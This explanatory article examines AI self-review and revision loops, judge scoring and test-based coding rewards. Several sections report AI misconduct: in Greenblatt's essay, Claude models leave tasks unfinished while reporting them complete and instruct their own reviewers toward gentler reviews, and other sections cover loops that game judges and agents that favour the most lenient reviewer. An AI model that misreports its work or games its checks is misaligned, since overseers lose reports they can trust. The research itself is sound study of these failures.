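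Even the narrower result is uncertain. The model wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its fresh-session reviews in English, and Song can't tell which kind of review this favoured. The experiment also provides little evidence about false beliefs, because Claude had planted the errors and so presumably knew they were errors. All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of them.

A reviewer in a fresh session may also lack information it needs, such as the business's plans for the invoice program. In Song's experiment, fresh-session review found 13% of the errors about whether the work suited its intended environment, while a single review in the session that produced the work found 18%. Fresh reviewers who were also given the original request found only 9%, so supplying context did not obviously help. Song did not test whether any of these differences were more than chance.

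### When the author's account persuades the reviewer

Reviewers often see a summary of the work as well as the work itself. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs on its own, usually reports what it has done. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes how such reports mislead reviewers. He relies mostly on his own experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

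In one of Greenblatt's examples, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to an asynchronous design, in which a program can do other work while it waits for a slow operation. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code, and the model said in its report that the old functions were there for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

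The model often identified an omission as soon as someone asked a direct question. In one case, it had written a set of questions that gave away part of their own answers. It showed examples without comment when asked for them, but immediately named the problem when asked whether there were any issues. The model could evidently detect these faults but didn't report them until someone asked. Asking can also cause false alarms. On one occasion, a model that was asked to look for issues repeatedly asked where the issue was, when there was none.

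Greenblatt got a reasonable picture of simpler cases by having a separate copy of the model review the work, with instructions to be critical and to distrust existing write-ups. On harder tasks, the write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer that the first model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer which kind of problem to look for. Models that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Reviewers' assessments could also be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs with overstated results looked better. He estimated that prompts and reviews designed for a specific issue solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another.

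All this comes from one researcher's experience, without a control group or a count of cases. Greenblatt often gives models very difficult tasks that are hard to check, and lets them run for a long time without supervision. He expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming when a person is closely involved. He also thought it about 70% likely that, within a year, the behaviour would be greatly reduced or no longer a main obstacle, even on tasks as hard for the models of that time as his were for the models he used.

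His main hypothesis is that poor rewards on hard-to-check tasks cause the behaviour. If a grader can't easily tell whether a task is complete, a model can earn a high reward by skipping a difficult part and not mentioning it. Training then reinforces work that looks finished and reports that make it look finished. This gap in reward coverage would affect the review as well as the draft, because the drafting model's account of its work would be less trustworthy where the reviewer most needs it.

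Greenblatt also considers other explanations. The models may not have understood the task or noticed the fault, which would make this a limit of ability. Habits from some training tasks may carry over badly to different ones. A model may also stop early because it is running out of context, the amount of text it can process at once. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, and he attributes most of that improvement to its larger context. But running out of context would not explain why a model's report omits the unfinished part. To test the reward hypothesis directly, researchers could train copies of one model with graders that differ only in how carefully they check the work, then count how often each copy's reports omit something unfinished.

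## How revision repairs some answers and spoils others

Revision can fix faults in an answer or damage parts that were fine. For tasks with right and wrong answers, two rates measure these effects. The recovery rate, r, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects. The harm rate, h, is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong.

### The arithmetic of a pass

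Let a be the accuracy before the pass. Revision repairs a fraction r of the wrong answers, which make up 1 − a of the total, and spoils a fraction h of the right ones, which make up a. So

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

This is positive only if a is below r/(r + h), the break-even accuracy.

If a revision pass corrects 30% of wrong answers (r = 0.3) and spoils 10% of right ones (h = 0.1), the break-even accuracy is 0.75. If the model starts at 0.60, the pass adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and removes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so accuracy rises to 0.66. If it starts at 0.90, the pass adds 0.03 and removes 0.09, so accuracy falls to 0.84.

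If the rates stay constant, each further pass multiplies the distance from 0.75 by 1 − r − h, which is 0.6 here. The lower score rises from 0.66 to 0.696 and then 0.718, while the higher one falls from 0.84 to 0.804 and then 0.782, and both tend to 0.75. At 0.75, the score stays level even though each pass still repairs 7.5% of all answers and spoils another 7.5%.

Revision is less likely to raise overall accuracy when the initial answers are already mostly correct. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that the recovery rate must be more than three times the harm rate at 75% accuracy, and more than nineteen times at 95%.

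In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the recovery and harm rates of 11 models by asking each question again after the model had answered. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B repaired 44.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.3% of its right ones, so its break-even accuracy was 84%. It started below that, at 71.0%, and its score rose to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo repaired 23.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 3.2% of its right ones, which put its break-even accuracy at 88%. It started above that, at 93.6%, so its score fell to 92.1%.

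The invoice program is an extreme case because it already passes every test, so a revision can only harm its tested behaviour. Reitich had a model revise 357 short programs that passed their tests, and the model broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from another model, it broke 100. A loop can guard against this by running the tests after each revision and restoring the old version if any fail, but this protects only behaviour the tests cover.

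Structure, by contrast, may start low because the reward left it out. Suppose only 25% of drafts are well structured, and revision repairs 20% of the bad ones and spoils 20% of the good ones. The share of well-structured drafts still rises to 35%. A gain from a low start is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer can tell good structure from bad.

### Why the rates change

Some wrong answers are easier to repair than others. Suppose that 50 of 100 wrong answers are slips, each with a 50% chance of repair in each pass, and the other 50 are misunderstandings, each with a 10% chance. The first pass repairs 30 answers, a recovery rate of 30%. Most of the remaining 70 are misunderstandings, so the rate falls to 24% in the second pass and 19% in the third, even if revision spoils no correct answers.

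The same effect may distinguish strong models from weak ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of a DeepSeek model's. DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5's kept rising, reaching 68% by the third. The hypothesis fits a few models so far, but if it holds more widely, a better model has fewer errors to repair and a lower chance of repairing each one.

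Changing the prompt also changes the rates, usually both at once. Averaged over three sets of questions, Llama3-8B had a recovery rate of 29% and a harm rate of 9% when Yang and colleagues simply asked again. A prompt that encouraged it to look for errors raised recovery to 49% and harm to 32%. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered recovery to 15% and harm to 4%. On these averages, the critical prompt repairs the largest share of wrong answers but has the lowest break-even accuracy, about 60%.

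A later paper by the same team, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), provides evidence on the other side. It derives the convergence formula and tests it over five rounds. With rates estimated from a single round, the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. For Llama3-8B, both rates stayed nearly constant. When the researchers supplied first answers that set the starting accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%, the final accuracy was always about the same.

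The set-up made constant rates more likely, because in each round the model received only its latest answer and the same prompt. In a loop that accumulates old drafts and critiques, the input changes every round. Some of the models also changed their answers so rarely that a nearly flat line would have fitted their results well.

### How early tests hid the harm

If an experimenter checks each answer against the answer key and stops revision once the answer is right, the harm rate is zero and accuracy can't fall, however poor the reviewer is. Under this rule, a program that guesses randomly among four options scores 25% on its first try, 44% after a second and 58% after a third.

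Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that part of the earlier success of self-correction came from using the answer key to decide which answers to revise. Without outside feedback, the models of that time did not improve on reasoning tasks. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems at first and 183 after one round of self-correction. When the researchers used the answer key to choose which answers to revise, GPT-4 solved 195.

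Reitich used these totals to show that you can't tell from a net score alone how many answers a model repaired and how many it spoiled. Without the key, GPT-4 spoiled eight more answers than it repaired, but it could have repaired anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers. With the key, it never revised a right answer, so its net gain of four came from exactly four repairs.

In a 2024 review, Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks using feedback from a prompted model. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback or after large-scale training for it. It also worked on a few unusually favourable tasks, such as those whose answers break down into separate parts.

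### Revising always, never or selectively

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement. It tested 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether stated correlations support a causal claim). Each model answered and then revised once without new information. Not every model completed every task, which left 82 combinations of model and task.

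Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 combinations on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The table gives six cases for which Zhang published the full counts. The break-even accuracies follow from those counts.

| Model | Task | First accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
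| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.6% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 88.6% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points, while the larger one lost 1.1, because the smaller model started at 17% and had far more wrong answers to correct than the larger one, which started at 89%.

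That 17% is suspiciously low. Other models also had odd scores on GSM8K, such as Qwen2.5-7B, which got 21.7% in Zhang's test but 91.9% in Yang and colleagues' test. Zhang documents one GSM8K run that limited answers to 256 tokens, which could cut off a worked solution. If something similar held the other models back, part of the large gain came from a second chance to finish an answer. A second pass may also partly be extra room to reason for reasoning models, since about half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first answers in a GSM8K run used up the token limit for reasoning.

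Zhang also gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least, and stronger encouragement to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

Selective revision is meant to keep the repairs and avoid the harm. Zhang trained a small classifier, called a gate, to decide whether to request a revision based on signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the format was right. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the gate. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every time raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it at 56.1% because it blocked the useful revisions.

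The gate's median gain over never revising was only 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.1 on GSM8K and 0.3 on Corr2Cause. It beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but in just 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that the gate's training and test examples were separate in every run.

A gate also needs examples of revisions labelled as helpful or harmful. Test results could supply the labels for whether code works, but someone would first have to judge many pairs of programs to label changes in structure.

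### Tasks that suit a second look

Stav and colleagues tested five models on tasks they chose because a second look might help. The clearest gains came on SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding these values is hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. On average, it removed about 66% of the errors.

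The published counts are shares of all answers, so they need converting into rates. On SAT, the models repaired between 50% and 100% of their wrong answers and spoiled at most 6% of their right ones. This is the pattern to hope for when a model can check an answer reliably.

The results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, look quite different. Accuracy rose for all five models, though the gain was statistically significant for only two. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5%, even though it spoiled 77% of its right answers and repaired only 12% of its wrong ones, because it started with eight times as many wrong answers as right ones. It was still more likely to be right after revision on questions it had first got right (23%) than on those it had first got wrong (12%). But some questions are easier than others, so a difference of about this kind would be expected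 even if the revision ignored the first answer, and the model seems to have been answering again more than correcting.

Stav and colleagues also asked whether the gains from revision depended on the type of task. They had two other models rate the subtasks of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, for how much reasoning they needed and how easily someone could check the answers. The average gain from revision correlated at 0.54 with the models' ratings of reasoning and 0.65 with their ratings of ease of checking.

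The word games are closer to design, because several moves may be reasonable. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Two of the Gemini models improved significantly after revising their clues. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. It treated a request to review its clue as a request for a different one. A model that revised the invoice program this way would replace a good structure as readily as a bad one.

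### Fixing a fault that the model knows about

Suppose a model revises only the answers it flags as wrong. Its recovery rate, r, is then the share of wrong answers it flags multiplied by the share of those it fixes. If it flags 60% of wrong answers and fixes half of those, r is 0.3. If it also flags 20% of right answers and spoils half of those, the share of right answers it spoils, h, is 0.1. With perfect detection, r would rise to 0.5 and h would fall to zero. But if the model could fix only 5% of the wrong answers it flagged, r would be 0.05 even with perfect detection.

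*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) separated three tasks: noticing that an answer is wrong, finding the faulty step and producing a better answer. The model wrote its reasoning one step at a time. When an answer key showed that the final answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty step, and a script sent it back to continue from the step before. This improved on ordinary step-by-step reasoning by 20 to 40% across eight models and six sets of problems.

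The answer key also kept revision from spoiling correct answers, so some gain was guaranteed. But a version that used the same key without dividing the reasoning into steps gained less, which suggests that clear steps helped the models find their mistakes. When the models had to judge correctness themselves, the method still improved accuracy overall, while some existing methods spoiled more answers than they fixed.

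Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, went further and told the models exactly what was wrong. They used writing tasks with rules that a program can check:

- Exact length: the text must have a given number of words and contain certain words or phrases.
- Lexical: certain words must appear, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a sentence.
- Compositional: the text must have a given number of sentences, and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length limit.

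After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation. If a draft was too long, it gave the current word count, the target and the number of words to delete. The loop ended when a draft met every rule or after eight revisions. The researchers ran 480 cases of each kind with 19 models.

Even with complete and correct feedback, the average success rate was only 55.5%. Averages for individual models ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Acting on exact feedback is therefore something the strongest current models do almost perfectly on these tasks, though many smaller ones don't. The share of exact-length tasks solved after each number of revisions shows how much the models differ:

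| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

The first drafts were almost equally bad, so the difference came from the revision. Jiang and colleagues confirmed this by giving different models the same drafts. When revising drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B itself in 15.8%.

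Recovery rates changed considerably from one revision to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed about 29% of its failing drafts in the first revision and 75% of those still failing in the fourth, perhaps because each revision brought the word count closer to the target. On lexical tasks, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 10% of its failing drafts in the first revision. At that rate, eight revisions would have raised its success from 33% to 72%, but it reached only 51%.

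Jiang and colleagues tested how models respond to a single request by holding the drafts fixed and varying the number of words to add or delete. Some models changed too little, and others handled additions and deletions differently. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from deleting ten words to adding twenty.

In 79 to 90% of the failed runs, depending on the kind of task, the model also produced a draft identical to an earlier one. Runs with more repetition in the first four revisions were much less likely to succeed in the next four, even after allowing for how far the draft still was from the target. A repeated draft is therefore a reasonable signal to stop, or at least to change something.

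Jiang and colleagues tried removing the earlier conversation when Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B had started to repeat themselves on an exact-length task. This made the models 42 and 49 percentage points more likely, respectively, to write something new in the next revision, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. On other tasks, removing the conversation sometimes made repetition worse.

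More rounds of revision did little for most of the smaller models. The researchers took 144 runs that had failed after eight revisions and allowed up to 32. Twelve succeeded, ten of them from Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 ran out of room for the conversation, and the remaining 113 still broke at least one rule after the last revision.

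## Why judged scores can rise while quality does not

A program can count the words in a draft, but it can't determine whether an essay is moving or whether an invoice program will be easy to extend. For tasks like these, a review loop usually relies on a judge, a model that scores each version, and revises the work to raise the score. A higher score may mean that the work has improved or that it now fits the judge's mistakes better.

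### A score as quality plus error

Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus the judge's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. A model writes k drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. How much better is that draft than an average one?

The highest of k draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value of about 1.03 for four draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Call this value m. The winning score is then, on average, m standard deviations above the mean, but part of that lead is luck. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, then

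expected gain in quality = ρ × m

in standard deviations of quality. With ten drafts and a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 0.77. A correlation of 0.5 means that the variance of the judge's errors is three times the variance of quality, so only a quarter of the rise in score is real. With a correlation of 0, quality doesn't improve at all, yet the winning score is still 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell these two cases apart.

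*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

In this model, choosing outputs by score improves quality slightly or not at all, and lowers it only if score and quality are negatively correlated. If quality does fall as the score rises, there must be another cause.

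### How quality can fall

One possibility is that the judge's errors are not normal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model with 6 billion weights as a stand-in for human raters and trained smaller judges on its verdicts. They then drew many answers to each prompt and kept the one that a small judge scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer rose at first and later fell. It followed the formula

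R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary output. (For the best of n answers, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.) The score peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

No one revised anything in this experiment, so selection alone can cause a fall. Gao and colleagues also prove that such a fall can't happen when the judges' errors are independent and normally distributed, so their judges must have made errors of some other kind.

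Suppose a judge scores 99% of drafts accurately but gives top marks to the other 1%, which contain some trick and are two standard deviations worse than average. With ten drafts, the highest-scoring one has an expected quality 1.20 standard deviations above that of an ordinary draft. With a hundred, a trick draft wins 63% of the time, and the winner's expected quality falls to 0.35 standard deviations below that of an ordinary draft.

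A loop that produces only four versions will rarely hit by chance on a draft that the judge mistakenly scores high. But the author revises to satisfy the judge's feedback. Suppose the judge overrates comments, and its feedback is that the three-hundred-line function in the invoice program is hard to follow. The author adds a comment above every block. The score goes up, but the function is now four hundred lines long and adding a second kind of discount is no easier. In a short loop, revisions like this are more likely than rare judging errors to cause a fall in quality.

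### The essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) say in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that they were the first to show judge and human scores diverging in a self-refinement loop when both used the same criteria. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both judge and author. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score and suggested changes. The author then rewrote the essay, and the process ran for five rounds.

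Three people scored each version using the same rubric, and none of them saw two versions from the same run. The researchers also had an "offline" judge, which used the same model and rubric, score each version without seeing the earlier rounds.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The judge and the human raters agreed on continued improvement only for conventions. On the other criteria, the human scores stopped rising after one round or fell in the last few rounds.

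The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, even though it was the same model as the author. Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the author exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but this can't be the whole explanation, so the conversation must also have contributed.

The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the judge and the author could see. When both saw one earlier round, the judge's scores rose above the human ones, and when both saw three, the gap was larger. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. This is hard to explain if a longer history by itself makes a judge lenient, because the mismatched pairs saw more rounds in total than the pair with one each. But with only 23 essays, the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that there was none.

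A sample run with GPT-3.5 gives some idea of what the scores measured. When the judge asked for deeper reflection on leadership, the author added two sentences at the end about how the experience had shaped its "understanding of leadership", and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returned the same essay word for word, and the judge lowered the depth score to 8 and the details score from 9 to 7.

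GPT-4's scores were also too high, but they were closer to the human scores, which rose in the later rounds. This is consistent with the problem being smaller in stronger models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human raters and models from 2025 or 2026. The newer evidence is more scattered.

In *The allure of iterative improvement loops (AI experiments)*, Johnson (2025) asked Google's Gemini to improve a blog post over ten rounds and found the result awkward, pretentious and worse than the original. This is one writer's opinion of one post, but it fits the same pattern.

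In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the engineer Wahi (2026) describes running loops that rewrite a model's instructions instead of its outputs. One rewrite raised the share of explanations a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects had not changed.

A score can mislead even when it is a simple calculation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a model's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code quality closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The model's replies then contained no ratings, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. The model's earlier ratings had usually been 4s and 5s, which were too high, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the broken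 instructions.

Wahi also found that judges of code gave too much credit for good names, tidy structure and comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the program runs. A revision loop could easily raise the score by improving the former without fixing the defects. These are field reports from one engineer, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so they show that such failures happen with 2026 models but not how often.

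Stronger judges may be harder to fool. *RLSR* (2025) used judges' scores as a training reward. Models quickly learned to trick small judges with misleading calculations and formatting, while GPT-4o resisted. But these were formal reasoning tasks, where a judge can check the steps, and an essay or a program's structure may offer nothing comparable to check.

An experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 had a different outcome. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports on agents that spent up to six days writing research papers and revising them using their own reviews and outside review tools. Over ten rounds of self-review on one paper, the agent never recommended acceptance. It mostly gave a "weak reject", which was milder than the human experts' verdict. The reviews identified many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents largely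 failed to fix them.

The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Under the score-plus-error model, when several judges score the same paper, the highest score is the most likely to be an overestimate, so an agent that can pick its judge can raise its score without changing the paper.

### Reviewing the same work again

A loop can also go wrong by finding too many faults. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether a second review helped, using the same 30 pieces of work as the earlier test of fresh-session review. Claude Opus 4.6 did every review in a fresh session. In one version, the second reviewer saw the work and questions from the first review. In another, it also saw an author's answers. In the last, it saw only the work, and Song pooled the complaints from both reviews.

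| Reviews | Complaints per piece | Planted errors found (of 5) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Two, with questions | 15.4 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Two, with questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Two, independent and pooled | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

(The score for a single review is higher than in the earlier study because Song changed the method for matching complaints to errors.)

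With questions and answers, the second review found an average of 0.37 new errors per piece and added 3.24 false alarms, or about nine false alarms for each new error. It found no new errors in half of the pieces. In a small pilot, a third round lowered F1 further, from 0.270 to 0.216.

Part of the drop in F1 comes from the scoring, which penalizes the reviewer for repeating a complaint about the same error. Leaving out the repeats shrinks the gap in average F1 between one review and two reviews with questions and answers by about two fifths.

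Song blames pressure on the reviewer to find something new once the obvious errors are gone. That may be true of reviewers who know about the first round, but it can't explain the worst result in the table, because the independent second reviewer didn't know about the first review. That reviewer added 4.47 false alarms, slightly fewer than a single review normally produces. Pooling two reviews adds their false alarms together, while both reviews find many of the same real errors.

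The study's best result supports this reading. When Song took three independent reviews and kept only the complaints that at least two of them shared, F1 rose to 0.393. That is well above any of the two-round versions but only a little above the 0.376 for one review, and Song reports no test of that difference. So the harm comes from accepting everything a second look turns up, not from the second look itself.

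A programmer looking for a security hole might accept nine false alarms to get one valid complaint, because they can dismiss the rest. But a model in a review loop may act on all ten, and each unnecessary revision could break something that worked. Song measured only the complaints, using planted errors and one model, so we don't know how much damage those revisions would do.

### Loops that do not settle

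Many review loops stop when the reviewer has nothing left to complain about. With a reviewer like Song's, that could take a very long time. If false alarms arrived independently at an average of 5.23 per review, only about one review in 190 would contain none, even for a perfect piece of work. (Real reviewers may raise fewer false alarms about better work.)

Practitioners have described loops that behave like this. *What if loops are the problem?*, AI Tinkerers' notice for a developer's talk, mentions an AI code review that was still finding new reasons not to release the program on its thirteenth pass. The developer responded by settling the list of required behaviours in advance and limiting the number of passes.

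Contrast Security, a company that sells software security tools, tested a loop in which the reviewers all saw the same problem but disagreed about how to fix it. The task was to build a secure way for users to change their email address. After three rounds and about half an hour, the central security problem remained and the list of findings had grown. The loop stopped only because it ran out of rounds. The company has some commercial interest in this result, but disagreement between reviewers is a plausible cause. For example, if one reviewer wants the tax calculation in its own function and another wants it next to the discounts, the author can keep moving it back and forth.

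A loop can just as easily fail in the opposite way, by stopping too soon. In the Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT approved nearly all its mathematics solutions, so a loop that waited for approval would usually have stopped immediately. In both cases, the stopping point depends more on how readily the reviewer approves work than on how good the work is.

### When to stop

Since neither a high score nor an empty list of complaints is a reliable signal, a loop that depends on a judge needs a fixed limit on rounds. The limit should probably be low, because in the essay experiment most of the improvement people could see came in the first round. Wahi allows three attempts to repair a rejected change, then abandons it and restores the last version that worked. A higher limit makes sense when a program supplies the feedback, as in the word-count tasks, where the best models needed several revisions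 to reach the target and then stopped.

A team could also set the limit by measurement. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of drafts increases. The team can therefore find roughly where quality peaks by having people rate a sample of results at a few different numbers of drafts. The proof covers choosing among drafts, not revising them, but the same measurement would work for a revision loop. People could rate twenty programs after zero, one, two and three rounds, and the team could use the number of rounds with the best ratings.

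The loop should also return its best version, which may not be its last. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* describes a symptom-detection loop that swung from one overcorrection to the next, and attempts to steer it made the swings worse. Letting the loop finish and then picking the iteration that had performed best succeeded.

Choosing the best version from a review loop requires a reliable way to compare them. If the judge's scores drift upward each round, the highest-scoring version will tend to be a late one whether or not the work has improved. A better method is to rescore all the versions, including the first draft, in fresh sessions and in random order. Averaging several scores per version also helps. If a single score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the average of four scores with independent errors has a correlation of 0.76, and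 the expected gain from choosing among ten drafts rises from 0.77 to 1.16 standard deviations. Averaging does not reduce an error that all four scores share, such as a bias toward comments.

The only remedy for shared errors is a final check that doesn't depend on the judge. In Wahi's system, mechanical checks can overrule the judge's approval, but the judge can't overrule them. The system also keeps some test cases out of the loop and warns if results improve only on the cases the loop has seen. For the invoice program, the final check could be a programmer who tries to add the second discount to both the first draft and the chosen version. The programmer's verdict has to come after the loop has ended. If it goes back to the author for another round, the next version may be written to please that programmer, and someone else will have to do the final check.

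## What coding rewards measure and leave out

Most published methods for training coding agents reward them for passing tests. Whether a review pass can add something the reward left out depends first on what those tests measure.

### From a pull request to a reward

Training tasks often come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describes a process that works roughly like this:

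1. Task: a script takes a pull request that fixed a reported problem, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the code to its state before the fix.
2. Validation: the tests must fail on the old code and pass once the fix is back in place. If they don't, another agent repairs the test script.
3. Run: the coding agent gets a description of the problem and the old code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can read files, run commands and make changes.
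4. Reward: when the agent stops, the script runs the hidden tests on its code. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
5. Update: training adjusts the weights to make successful runs more likely.

The update usually compares several runs at the same task. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, give the formula they use at Xiaomi, a Chinese technology company. A run's advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, is

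A = R − R̄

where R is the run's reward and R̄ is the average reward of all runs at that task. Suppose 16 runs attempt the invoice program and four pass. The average is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The version with the three-hundred-line function gets the same 0.75 as one with short, clear functions.

If all 16 runs of a task pass, every advantage is zero, and Dong and colleagues leave the task out of that update. An agent that always passes a task therefore learns nothing more from it, however bad its code is.

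Some recipes reward code only for its behaviour on tests. *CodeMidas* (2026) trains agents on the results of automatically written tests, with no model scoring the code. Rewarding the share of tests passed is finer-grained, though it still depends only on behaviour. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports that this leads to no higher final performance than all-or-nothing rewards, because passing more tests is an unreliable sign of getting closer to a fully correct program.

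### What a test can detect

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test of an invoicing program will catch a wrong total if its input includes an order that triggers the error. If no test includes a refund, the program can get every refund wrong and still pass.

Tests don't measure most of what programmers mean by design. If the tax calculation appears in three places, all three copies can still give the right answer. Naming a variable "x2" instead of "net_price" doesn't change the number it holds. If the discount module directly uses the tax module's internal data, the results are correct for now, but this will cause trouble when someone changes the tax module.

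Tests depend on a program's structure when they call part of it by name, but then they require the structure of the original solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. Such a test could fail a better-organised invoice program just because it lacks a function with the expected name.

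Tests could measure how easy code is to change, but only if there is a later change to test. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses pairs of consecutive pull requests to do this. In one example, a person's code and an agent's code both passed the tests for the first task. An agent then made the next change to both, and only the version built on the person's code passed. A reward based on the first task would have been 1 for both. Standard measures of maintainability generally didn't explain such differences, so adding one to the reward might not have helped.

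In the process above, the task ends with the first set of tests, so the agent loses no reward for writing a function that would make the next change twice as hard. But Dong and colleagues' agents often take more than 100 turns, and an agent that writes convoluted code early on may fail later in the same run. Longer training tasks should therefore encourage good design to some extent, even if the reward consists only of tests.

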